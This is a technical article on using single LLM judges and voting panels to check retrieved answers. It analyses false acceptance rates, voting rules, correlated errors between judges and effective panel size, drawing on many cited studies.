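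Yu and colleagues found that an operator cannot reliably catch these models' wrong approvals by looking for low confidence, where confidence is the probability a model assigned to its own verdict. On the yes-or-no scale, every model averaged over 95% confidence on both right and wrong verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 3, Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, averaging 91% confidence on right approvals and 87% on wrong ones. Confidence may still carry some information despite the similar averages, but a cut-off based on it would probably remove many right approvals along with the wrong ones.

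Superficial features of a passage also affected the verdicts. Making a low-rated passage longer without changing its meaning tended to raise its grade. Words from the query could also raise a passage's grade, but *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) found only a weak correlation between word overlap and the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to a non-relevant document being relevant.

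Single judges have done far better elsewhere. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge its own answers to real questions about South Korean fire-safety rules. The judge compared each answer with the official reply from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers then rated the answers.

| Share of all answers | Researchers rated it correct | Researchers rated it incorrect |
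| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge approved | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejected | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The false acceptance rate is 0.9 / (0.9 + 27.1), or about 3%, with a recall of 85%. The rate is imprecise because it rests on only a few wrong approvals, but it is clearly well below those of the TREC judges. The wrongly approved answers tended to be generic and leave out a necessary name, such as the ministry responsible. Most of the wrongly rejected answers contained more detail than a brief official reply. Kumar and colleagues' result with news summaries also suggests that when several answers are acceptable, a judge with a reference tends to penalize harmless differences from it.

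Singh and colleagues report the other favourable result. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 their rubric and 100 borderline pairs of queries and cached answers, and it agreed with the human verdict on 99. They do not say how many of the pairs were wrong matches, so the false acceptance rate is unknown. If 23 were wrong, the same share as in Xin and Abouelseoud's chat data, and the one disagreement was a wrong approval, the rate would be 1 in 23, or about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 22%.

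The audit is also the paper's only test of an LLM judge. The simulations that measure how much Krites improves the cache use the benchmark's labels instead of a judge, so they show what the cache could gain from a judge that always agreed with those labels.

### Why the rates differ so much

The official answers explain much of the low rate for fire-safety questions. A judge with a reference can compare the two answers, and a wrong one usually differs visibly from the official one. Without a reference, the judge has to work out what a right answer should contain. Even with the correct answer, though, the best judges in Laddha and colleagues' tests reached only 76% to 80% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

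The approval rate also depends on how closely the wrong answers resemble right ones. On Farzi and Dietz's scale, 0 means irrelevant and 1 means related to the query without answering it, so grade 1 roughly matches the definition of a hard negative. If an overall grade of 2 or 3 counts as approval, Llama 3 8B approved 41% of the passages that people had graded 0 and 65% of those they had graded 1.

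Saha and colleagues measured the same effect with search rankings. For each query, they merged the results of many search systems into one ranking, then asked three models about non-relevant Wikipedia articles from different parts of that ranking. The table shows the results for their 2009 queries.

| Judge | Recall | False acceptance, ranks 1–100 | False acceptance, ranks 400–500 | False acceptance, ranks 700–800 |
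| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 70% | 58% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 19% | 13% | 10% |

For the two GPT models, the false acceptance rate was nearly twice as high at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. A question-answering service usually sends its judge only the closest match, so the wrong answers the judge sees are top-ranked ones. Adding random wrong answers to a test sample would therefore make the false acceptance rate look lower than it is in use.

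The table also shows how much the choice of model matters. The GPT models rejected about 40% of the relevant articles, so part of their advantage comes from being stricter. They were also better at telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones. If Llama's approvals were vetoed at random until its recall fell to 61%, its false acceptance rate among the top 100 would still be about 47%, more than twice that of GPT-4.1-mini. The GPT models' low recall may be less of a problem for stored answers, which are usually short, because in another part of the study models had trouble finding a small relevant passage in a long article.

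When Kumar and colleagues tested judges on a set of answers written by retrieval-based assistants, a stronger model did not make up for the lack of a source. Their most capable judge had an F1 of 0.217 at finding errors when it saw only the answer, while a mid-tier judge that also saw the source scored 0.336. The prices of their judges differed by a factor of 10 or more, so adding the source may improve results more cheaply than buying a better model.

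Even a strong model with all the information it needs may approve many wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with people on one of Singh and colleagues' 100 pairs, but GPT-5 approved a larger share of the wrong answers in *RAL2M* than the small open models did on average. The most likely reason is that the wrong answers in *RAL2M* were harder to spot. Singh and colleagues' pairs came from logs of real chats and searches, where many mismatches may be obvious to anyone who reads both texts. For *RAL2M*, Hong and colleagues generated queries to match a stored question's topic but not its intent, and they counted vague queries as mismatches. A bank or subscription service whose store contains many closely related procedures can expect more wrong answers that are on topic but miss the intent.

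## Voting rules and what they do to the error rates

A panel needs a rule for combining its judges' verdicts on an answer, and the choice of rule can matter more than the number of judges. In the main example below, three judges let through 22% of wrong answers under one common rule and 3% under another. If the judges are as lenient as GPT-5 was in *RAL2M*, a majority vote of three can let through more wrong answers than a single judge.

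### Counting approvals, rejections and weights

Most rules count approvals. Under a k-of-n rule, a panel of n judges approves an answer when at least k of them approve it.

| Rule | The panel approves when | k with 3 judges | k with 14 judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any approval | at least one judge approves | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | more than half of the judges approve | 2 | 8 |
| Unanimity | every judge approves | 3 | 14 |
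| Veto by v judges | fewer than v judges reject | 4 − v | 15 − v |

Under a veto rule, an answer is rejected if at least v of the n judges reject it. If every judge votes, this is the same as a k-of-n rule with k = n − v + 1. Requiring unanimous approval is therefore the same as letting any one judge veto. Jain and colleagues let any 4 of their 14 judges veto a piece of feedback, so approval took at least 11 votes.

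In a weighted vote, each judge has a fixed weight, and the panel approves an answer when the combined weight of the approving judges exceeds a threshold. Suppose one trusted judge has a weight of 2, two others have a weight of 1 each, and approval requires a combined weight of more than 2. The trusted judge can then block any answer, but needs one of the others to approve it. With equal weights and a threshold of half the total weight, a weighted vote is the same as a majority vote.

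### Three independent judges

Suppose each of n judges approves a wrong answer with probability f, and no judge's verdict carries information about another's. The probability that one particular group of i judges approves while the rest reject is f^i (1 − f)^(n − i). There are C(n, i) ways to choose such a group, so the panel's false acceptance rate under a k-of-n rule is the binomial sum

F = Σ C(n, i) f^i (1 − f)^(n − i), for i from k to n

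For three judges, the formula gives 3f² − 2f³ under majority vote and f³ under unanimity. Replacing f with the judges' recall r gives the panel's recall.

The table applies these formulas to three copies of the earlier example judge, which has a recall of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.30. The last two columns assume 1,000 queries, with 40% of the retrieved answers right.

| Rule | Recall | False acceptance rate | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections |
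| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge | 0.900 | 0.300 | 180 | 40 |
| Any approval | 0.999 | 0.657 | 394 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 0.972 | 0.216 | 130 | 11 |
| Unanimity | 0.729 | 0.027 | 16 | 108 |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of error. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates wrong approvals but rejects more than a quarter of the right answers. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, as in the earlier example, the total harm is 1,840 units for the single judge, about 1,310 for the majority and about 270 for unanimity.

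Requiring a unanimous vote is harder to justify when the retriever is good. If 80% of retrieved answers are correct, moving from majority to unanimity would stop 38 more wrong answers per 1,000 queries but also reject an additional 194 correct ones.

### When a majority approves more wrong answers than one judge

If the same judges approve 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the majority's false acceptance rate is 3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³ = 0.648. This is higher than a single judge's 0.6, and adding judges raises it further.

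| Independent judges, majority vote | Rate if each judge approves 30% of wrong answers | Rate if each judge approves 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.683 |
| 11 | 0.078 | 0.753 |

To see why, add two judges to a panel of n = 2m + 1. They can change the verdict only if the existing panel was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. On a wrong answer, these cases change the false acceptance rate by

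C(n, m) · [f(1 − f)]^(m + 1) · (2f − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative when f is below one half. So with equal, independent judges, majority voting reduces wrong approvals only if each judge rejects more than half of wrong answers.

This is one half of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns voters who each have the same, independent probability of being correct. If that probability is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct decision, and the likelihood approaches certainty as the jury grows. Below one half, a larger jury does worse. A judge of retrieved answers has one probability of being correct on right answers and another on wrong ones, so the theorem applies twice:

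- On right answers, the panel's recall rises towards 1 if r is above one half, and falls towards 0 if r is below it.
- On wrong answers, the panel's false acceptance rate falls towards 0 if f is below one half, and rises towards 1 if f is above it.

A judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to predict the accuracy of a majority vote, because it combines the error rates on right and wrong answers. Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*, applied the theorem to doctors who score medical images, and calculated that a majority of three readers who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. A judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.60 is also right 80% of the time if 80% of the retrieved answers are right. But a majority of three such judges is right only 84.8% of the time, and a very large panel is right only 80% of the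 time because it approves everything.

Lenient judges can still form a useful panel if approval requires more than a simple majority. The next table is for five independent judges, each with a recall of 0.90.

| Approvals required | Recall | Rate if each judge approves 30% of wrong answers | Rate if each judge approves 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.683 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.031 | 0.337 |
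| 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 0.002 | 0.078 |

Requiring four approvals gives higher recall and a lower false acceptance rate than using a single judge, even with the judges who approve 60% of wrong answers. In a large independent panel, the share of judges who approve settles near r for right answers and near f for wrong ones, so any required share between f and r separates right answers from wrong ones. Majority vote sets the required share at one half, which is too low for judges who approve 60% of wrong answers.

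*The Calculus of Committee Composition* points out that majority rule gives every judge equal weight and so ignores differences in accuracy. If one judge approves 10% of wrong answers and two others approve 40%, the majority approves 20.8%, about twice the rate of the best judge. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the panel approves 6.4%, and its recall is 0.891 if each judge's is 0.90. An operator can set such weights by hand or train them on labelled examples.

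Judges of unequal accuracy can outperform equally accurate judges with the same average. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a jury whose members are correct with probabilities 1, 1 and 0.1, an average of 0.7. Its majority is always correct, whereas the majority of three jurors at 0.7 each is correct with probability 0.784. However, an operator who already knew which judges were perfect could use one of them alone.

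### When judges share their mistakes

Real judges are not independent. In the simplest model of dependence, all the judges cast one shared vote with probability ρ, and otherwise vote independently. The shared vote approves a wrong answer with probability f, as any single judge would. The panel's false acceptance rate is therefore

ρf + (1 − ρ)F

where F is the rate for an independent panel. The formula for recall has the same form. In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two judges' errors on wrong answers. The table returns to three judges with a recall of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.30.

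| ρ | Majority: recall | Majority: false acceptance | Unanimity: recall | Unanimity: false acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.729 | 0.027 |
| 0.2 | 0.958 | 0.233 | 0.763 | 0.082 |
| 0.4 | 0.943 | 0.250 | 0.797 | 0.136 |
| 0.7 | 0.922 | 0.275 | 0.849 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.300 |

When the correlation between judges is ρ = 0.4, a unanimity rule approves five times as many wrong answers as the independent formula predicts. It still cuts wrong approvals by more than half compared with a single judge, while majority vote cuts them by only a sixth. A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured 0.391 across nine LLM judges, whose majority was right 72.0% of the time instead of the roughly 94% expected from independent votes.

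*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that panels with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy, depending on what causes the correlation. Two other models illustrate this.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) studies voters who each copy an opinion leader's vote with a set probability. Each voter copies or ignores the leader separately, unlike in the shared-vote model. Several judges trained on the output of one stronger model might behave a little like this.

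*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) instead uses a beta-binomial model, in which some items are harder than others for every judge. For wrong answers, the model draws each answer's approval probability from a beta distribution with parameters fs and (1 − f)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is higher, these probabilities are closer to 0 or 1, so the judges tend to all reject a wrong answer or all approve it.

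The rates below are calculated from the models, assuming that each judge approves 30% of wrong answers. In all three dependent panels, the pairwise correlation between judges is 0.4. In the opinion-leader model, this means each judge copies an outside leader 63% of the time.

| How the votes arise | Majority of three | Unanimity of three | Majority of a very large panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
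| Independent votes | 0.216 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Shared vote | 0.250 | 0.136 | 0.12 |
| Opinion leader | 0.274 | 0.124 | 0.30 |
| Some answers harder for all | 0.278 | 0.122 | 0.25 |

The models with dependent judges give roughly the same false acceptance rate for three judges but different rates for a very large panel. As judges are added, the rate falls to 0.12 in the shared-vote model but climbs back to that of a single judge in the opinion-leader model, because the majority of a large panel reproduces the leader's verdict. An operator who has measured only the correlation between pairs of judges therefore cannot tell whether a fourth and fifth judge would help.

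According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority vote can do better than the average voter even when votes are correlated, under certain conditions on the voters' competence and dependence. Beating the average judge is a modest standard, though, because a service could use its best judge alone.

### Asking the same judge again

Calling one judge several times and taking the majority looks like a cheap way to get a panel. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose a method of this kind. A model answers the same question many times, a judge checks each answer, and a majority of K further judge calls checks the answers that passed. Rautenberg and Schippkus note that the same LLM can make all the calls, each in a fresh context. If the calls are independent and each approves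 a wrong answer with probability f below one half, the majority's false acceptance rate is at most

e^(−2K(½ − f)²)

For f = 0.30, this bound first falls below 1% at 58 calls.

The guarantee concerns one fixed input, so f here is the judge's probability of approving that answer. Repeated calls about the same answer may well be independent, because the model makes fresh random choices each time. But a measured false acceptance rate is an average over many wrong answers, and a judge may approve some of them almost every time.

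A judge that approves 20% of wrong answers with probability 0.9 and the other 80% with probability 0.15 would also have an average false acceptance rate of 0.30.

| Votes, decided by majority | Repeated calls to this judge | Independent judges with the same average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.243 | 0.216 |
| 9 | 0.204 | 0.099 |
| Very many | 0.200 | 0 |

Running the same judge several times and taking a vote removes the mistakes it makes by chance, but makes the mistakes it usually makes nearly certain. At a temperature of 0, repetition has no effect. Adding a different judge can correct both kinds of mistake, provided it has trouble with different answers.

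Rautenberg and Schippkus's experiment used a program instead of an LLM as the judge, so it cannot show how real judges behave. The program flipped the correct labels independently with probability 0.25, and majorities of up to 17 such votes matched the formula over 10,000 runs. Because the program made the votes independent, the match does not support assuming independence for judge votes, though Rautenberg and Schippkus take it as support for assuming independence on simple tasks.

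Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested repeated voting with real LLM judges. Six models decided whether research reports and the logs of coding agents met stated requirements, voting up to nine times per item at a temperature of 1. Voting raised balanced accuracy by at most 1.2 points on research reports and 4.5 points on coding logs. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes.

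One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points on coding logs with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On about 20% of the items, it was wrong more often than right. A single call gave the correct verdict on 10.5% of those items, and a majority of five calls on only 4.4%. A majority of nine calls was correct on none of them, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine calls to sort the items. The advantage of using a different judge is clearer from another of their results, in which the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs.

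Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, found a similar split between easy and hard items. They counted how many of 11 votes were correct on each item, using Llama-3.3-70B on one dataset and GPT-4 on another. The binomial formula predicts a single peak, but the counts clustered near 0 and 11. The majority's error rate stayed about level as the number of votes grew, while the formula predicted a steady fall.

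Qu and colleagues fitted the binomial formula and a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, one for easy items and one for hard, to about 50 labelled items per dataset. Across 11 datasets and five models, the binomial formula missed the actual error rate by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. The mixture missed by 6 to 9 points, which is still too imprecise to replace measuring the panel directly.

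### Calling a third judge only when two disagree

A majority vote among three judges rarely needs all three votes. If the first two agree, the third cannot change the verdict, and if they disagree, the third decides it. Calling the third judge only when the first two disagree therefore gives the same verdict as always calling all three, whether or not the judges' errors are correlated. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) relies on the same fact to work out how often each of its three LLM judges casts the deciding vote.

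*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) uses this scheme to check answers against reference answers. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B vote first, and GPT-3.5-turbo votes if they disagree. The scheme is equivalent to a simple majority vote because the third model judges the answer independently. If it also read the first two verdicts, it might vote differently, and the result would no longer be a simple majority.

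Calling the third judge only when the first two disagree saves calls without changing the error rates. If the first two disagree on a share d of the answers, the average number of calls per answer is 2 + d. For three independent example judges, with 40% of answers right, d is 0.32, so the average is 2.32 calls instead of 3. Correlated judges disagree less often, so they save more calls. Badshah and Sajjad's first two judges disagreed on up to 44.3% of answers in a dataset of questions about recent events, which means up to 2.44 calls per answer. The choice of reserve judge affects only the cost, so it makes sense to reserve the most expensive one unless the two cheaper judges disagree very often.

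This scheme makes users wait for two rounds of judging whenever the first two judges disagree. Gottlieb and Hussain, who recommend the same scheme for medical images, trace it to COSMOS, a NASA operating system for spacecraft computers. COSMOS could run the third computation only if the first two disagreed, or start all three and act as soon as two agreed. A service can do the same with its judges. Starting all three at once always uses three calls, but users then wait for the slowest judge only if the other two disagree.

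Requiring unanimity saves even more calls, because one rejection is enough to reject an answer. If 40% of answers are right and the three example judges vote one after another, stopping at the first rejection, the service makes an average of 1.92 calls per answer. Right answers take the longest because every judge has to approve them.

### Ties and missing votes

A panel with an even number of judges can tie. Qu and colleagues avoid this by using only odd numbers. Majority vote, defined as more than half, rejects ties, but an implementation that approves at half or more accepts them. With four independent example judges, rejecting ties gives a recall of 0.948 and a false acceptance rate of 0.084. Approving them raises these to 0.996 and 0.348, so the panel approves more wrong answers than a single judge. Rautenberg and Schippkus define a strict majority, but their formula requires only half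 the votes when the number of judges is even. They tested only odd numbers, for which the definition and the formula give the same result.

A judge can also time out or return something unreadable. Jain and colleagues report that this happened to 9.7% of verdicts, or about 1.4 of the 14 votes on each item. When all 14 judges vote, requiring 11 approvals is the same as letting any 4 judges veto an answer. When votes are missing, the two rules can give different results, because a missing vote counts against the answer under the first rule and in its favour under the second.

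The table shows the effect on three independent example judges if each vote goes missing with probability 0.1, regardless of whether the answer is right.

| Treatment of a missing vote | Majority: recall | Majority: false acceptance | Unanimity: recall | Unanimity: false acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No votes missing | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.729 | 0.027 |
| Count it as a rejection | 0.905 | 0.179 | 0.531 | 0.020 |
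| Leave it out and apply the rule to the rest | 0.930 | 0.187 | 0.753 | 0.050 |
| Count it as an approval | 0.977 | 0.309 | 0.754 | 0.051 |

Under unanimity, leaving out missing votes nearly doubles the false acceptance rate, because a wrong answer with missing votes needs approval from only one or two judges instead of three. If all the votes are missing, the service has to reject the answer, as the table assumes.

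Jain and colleagues prefer the veto rule partly because missing votes barely affect it. Repairing badly formatted verdicts cut the share of missing votes to 3.5%. This reduced the majority rule's largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback from 14.8% to 4.8%, but hardly changed the veto rule's results. They also found that a rule requiring 10 approvals did worse because it treated missing votes as "invalid". But over 92% of their feedback was valid, and they wanted to estimate that share accurately, so giving feedback the benefit of the doubt usually helped. A service that instead wants to avoid wrong approvals should count a missing vote as a rejection, as it would with a single judge.

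Peng and colleagues gave unreadable verdicts a random label, which is reasonable in a benchmark because it favours neither class. In a live service, this would approve some answers at random. Calling the failed judge again, or a backup, recovers some of the recall that strict counting loses.

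## Choosing judges that do not make the same mistakes

Adding a judge can reduce wrong approvals only if that judge rejects some of the wrong answers that the others approve. Equally accurate judges can differ widely in how many of these answers they reject, and an operator can measure the difference with the labelled sample used to estimate the false acceptance rate.

### Phi and the effective number of judges

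For each judge, mark every item in the sample with 1 if the verdict was wrong and 0 if it was right. For a pair of judges, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of items that each gets wrong, and p₁₂ the share that both get wrong. With independent errors, p₁₂ would be close to p₁p₂. The phi coefficient measures the excess:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

φ is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for judges that err on exactly the same items. For example, two independent judges that each approve 30% of wrong answers would both approve 9% of them. If they both approve 17.4% instead, φ is (0.174 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.4.

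For a panel of k judges, average φ over all the pairs. The effective number of judges is then

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

By a formula from survey sampling, the average of k votes that all have the same pairwise correlation φ has the same variance as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. For nine judges with an average φ of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

Five judges with the same φ are equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and three are equivalent to 1.68, so the last four of the nine add very little. As the number of judges, k, grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6 in this example. Only judges with less correlated errors could raise that limit.

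### Nine judges worth about two

The figures in that example come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The study used 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had 100 human labels, and the most common label counted as correct.

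| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The majority vote beat the best judge by 0.2 points on MNLI, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and scored below the best judge on the other two datasets. Kohli needed the labels to identify the best judge, but an operator with a labelled sample can do the same.

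The last row comes from a simulation by Kohli, who first estimated how often each judge confused one label with another at low, moderate and high levels of human disagreement. The simulation drew each judge's vote independently at those rates, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority. The simulated judges so made more mistakes on items that people found hard. This shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI. The simulation does not account for items that may be easy for people but hard for every LLM.

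All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with over 99.9% in the simulation. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than majority labels on items where the judges disagreed, which were right only 63.1% of the time.

Removing a judge made the majority vote more accurate in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o. Apart from one method with unstable results, more complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

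These are classification tasks, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. The value of φ could be higher or lower for judges of retrieved answers, such as those in *RAL2M*.

### Shared errors in other tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models, mainly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. This measure does not work for yes-or-no judges, because two wrong verdicts on the same item are always identical. The relevant measure for them is how often both are wrong at once.

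More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. This makes it harder to choose a panel, since the most accurate models are the obvious candidates.

A majority vote also fell short of the best model in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answered 84.3% correctly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and three others also beat the majority. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If 15 models each had that accuracy and made errors independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers. Some of the hardest questions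 also concerned a document the models had not received or a ruling too recent for their training data, so they lacked the same information.

Judges with very different designs can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets of essays, dialogues and other texts rated on graded scales. The median verdict of the three LLMs repeated Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 items. For a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, the median repeated 73 of 84 wrong answers.

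The overlap was smaller across all of Jev's errors on these datasets. The LLM judges repeated 58% to 68% of them, depending on the dataset, compared with the 27% to 54% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Some of the confident errors may also come from debatable labels, because the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items with more than one rater. Even so, the median of the three LLMs was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any dataset, including two with yes-or-no verdicts.

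### Measure φ on the wrong answers

Kohli's φ covers every item, which suits a study of accuracy. An operator who wants fewer wrong approvals should compute φ only on the answers that people have labelled wrong. The correlation over the whole sample can mislead in either direction, as two invented pairs of judges show. The judges within each pair have the same error rates.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
| --- | --- | --- |
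| Share of retrieved answers that are right | 80% | 50% |
| Recall of each judge | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| False acceptance rate of each judge | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| φ on right answers | 0 | 0 |
| φ on wrong answers | 0.60 | 0 |
| φ on all answers | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Pair A looks fairly independent overall because most answers are right, and the judges' errors on those answers do not overlap. If a third judge of the same kind joins them and the panel must be unanimous, the shared-vote model predicts that the panel will approve 10% of wrong answers with a φ of 0.26, but 19% with the true value of 0.60.

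The errors of the two judges in Pair B are highly correlated overall, even though the judges err independently within the correct answers and within the wrong ones. Both judges are lenient, so nearly all their errors are approvals of wrong answers, and this alone produces the overall correlation. An operator who rejected the pair because of its overall φ would lose a second judge that can catch wrong answers the first one approves.

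Real judges can also share wrong approvals much more often than wrong rejections. Rao and Callison-Burch took the Decider's six most confident wrong approvals and six most confident wrong rejections on HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies about health. The three LLM judges made the same error in 13 of 18 verdicts on the wrong approvals, but in only 3 of 18 on the wrong rejections. The sample is tiny, but a single rate for both kinds of error would have hidden the difference.

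In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured φ on wrong items only. They made true statements false by changing a number or a name, then asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B whether each statement was correct. For example, all three accepted a release date for the film *Pacific Rim* that was two days late.

| Alteration | φ on false statements | Approved by all three judges | Expected with independent errors |
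| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 0.402 | 19.3% | 7.2% |
| Name | 0.368 | 3.0% | 0.2% |

If the three judges made errors independently, the expected rate of unanimous wrong approvals would be the product of their false acceptance rates. The observed rate was 2.7 times the expected rate for altered numbers and 13 times for altered names, but unanimous wrong approvals were still far more common for altered numbers. An operator should therefore look at the observed rate as well as the ratio.

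φ can also be low because one judge is much stricter than the other. Suppose a strict judge approves 10% of wrong answers and a lenient one approves 40%, including every one that the strict judge approves. φ is then only 0.41, although the lenient judge would never veto a wrong approval by the strict one.

Calculating φ only on wrong answers requires a larger labelled sample. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items. If the same holds for wrong answers and 80% of retrieved answers are right, the operator would have to label 1,000 to 1,500 pairs to find 200 to 300 wrong ones.

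### Different vendors

Using models from different companies doesn't reliably diversify a panel. In Kohli's study, φ averaged 0.389 for pairs from different developers and about 0.436 for the two pairs from the same one. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), and the least correlated, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout (0.161), both combined models from different developers, so the choice of models mattered much more than the number of companies. Keeping only the best judge from each developer gave an effective number of 1.93, below the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel drawn from the nine.

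Kim and colleagues also found a modest effect. On the larger leaderboard, the baseline rate of agreement on wrong answers was 40%. A shared developer raised it by about 7 percentage points, and a shared base architecture by about 8. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 come from different companies but gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested combinations in which a team of models could replace a judge's verdict. Pairing a model that tended to avoid committing to a verdict with a decisive one reduced the overlap in errors, but adding a model from another family did not. The combination with the least overlap improved on its judge by 10.0 points, and the one with the most overlap improved by 3.0. The best combination reached only as many correct verdicts as a smaller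 judge working alone.

### Different prompts

Rewording the prompt barely changed how much the errors of Kohli's nine judges overlapped. New wording, a reversed order of labels and a higher temperature each left the effective number of independent judges between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94 and made the majority vote less accurate. Every judge received the same new prompt in these tests, so the results do not show what happens when each judge has a different one.

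Other studies varied the prompt within a panel. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 495 items under two prompts. On 439 of them, its two scores either both matched the human score or both missed it. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked judges to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real results, and any improvement from mixing them was within noise.

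In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), however, combining five rewordings of a prompt gave more reliable verdicts than combining different models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of different models had less bias when their prompts and rating scales also differed. It also found little further benefit from using more than three judges.

One possible explanation is that rewording the prompt, like calling one judge repeatedly, averages out errors that vary with the phrasing but not mistakes that the model makes under any wording. Before paying for another model, a service could try two or three new prompts on its best judge and check whether it rejects any of the wrong answers it approved with the original prompt.

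### Better evidence

Giving the judges evidence produced the clearest reduction in shared errors. When Zhou and Lin supplied a trusted reference with each altered statement, unanimous wrong approvals fell to zero for both numbers and names. These errors were easy to catch because each reference directly contradicted the altered detail. On 190 false scientific claims, where the evidence was a research abstract that the judges had to interpret, φ fell from 0.312 to 0.108 and unanimous wrong approvals fell from 10 to none. The individual judges also improved, accepting 2% to 6% of the false claims with the abstract, compared with 10% to 43% without it.

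Without evidence, a panel of larger models (27 to 72 billion parameters) unanimously approved 21 of the 190 false claims, twice as many as the small models did.

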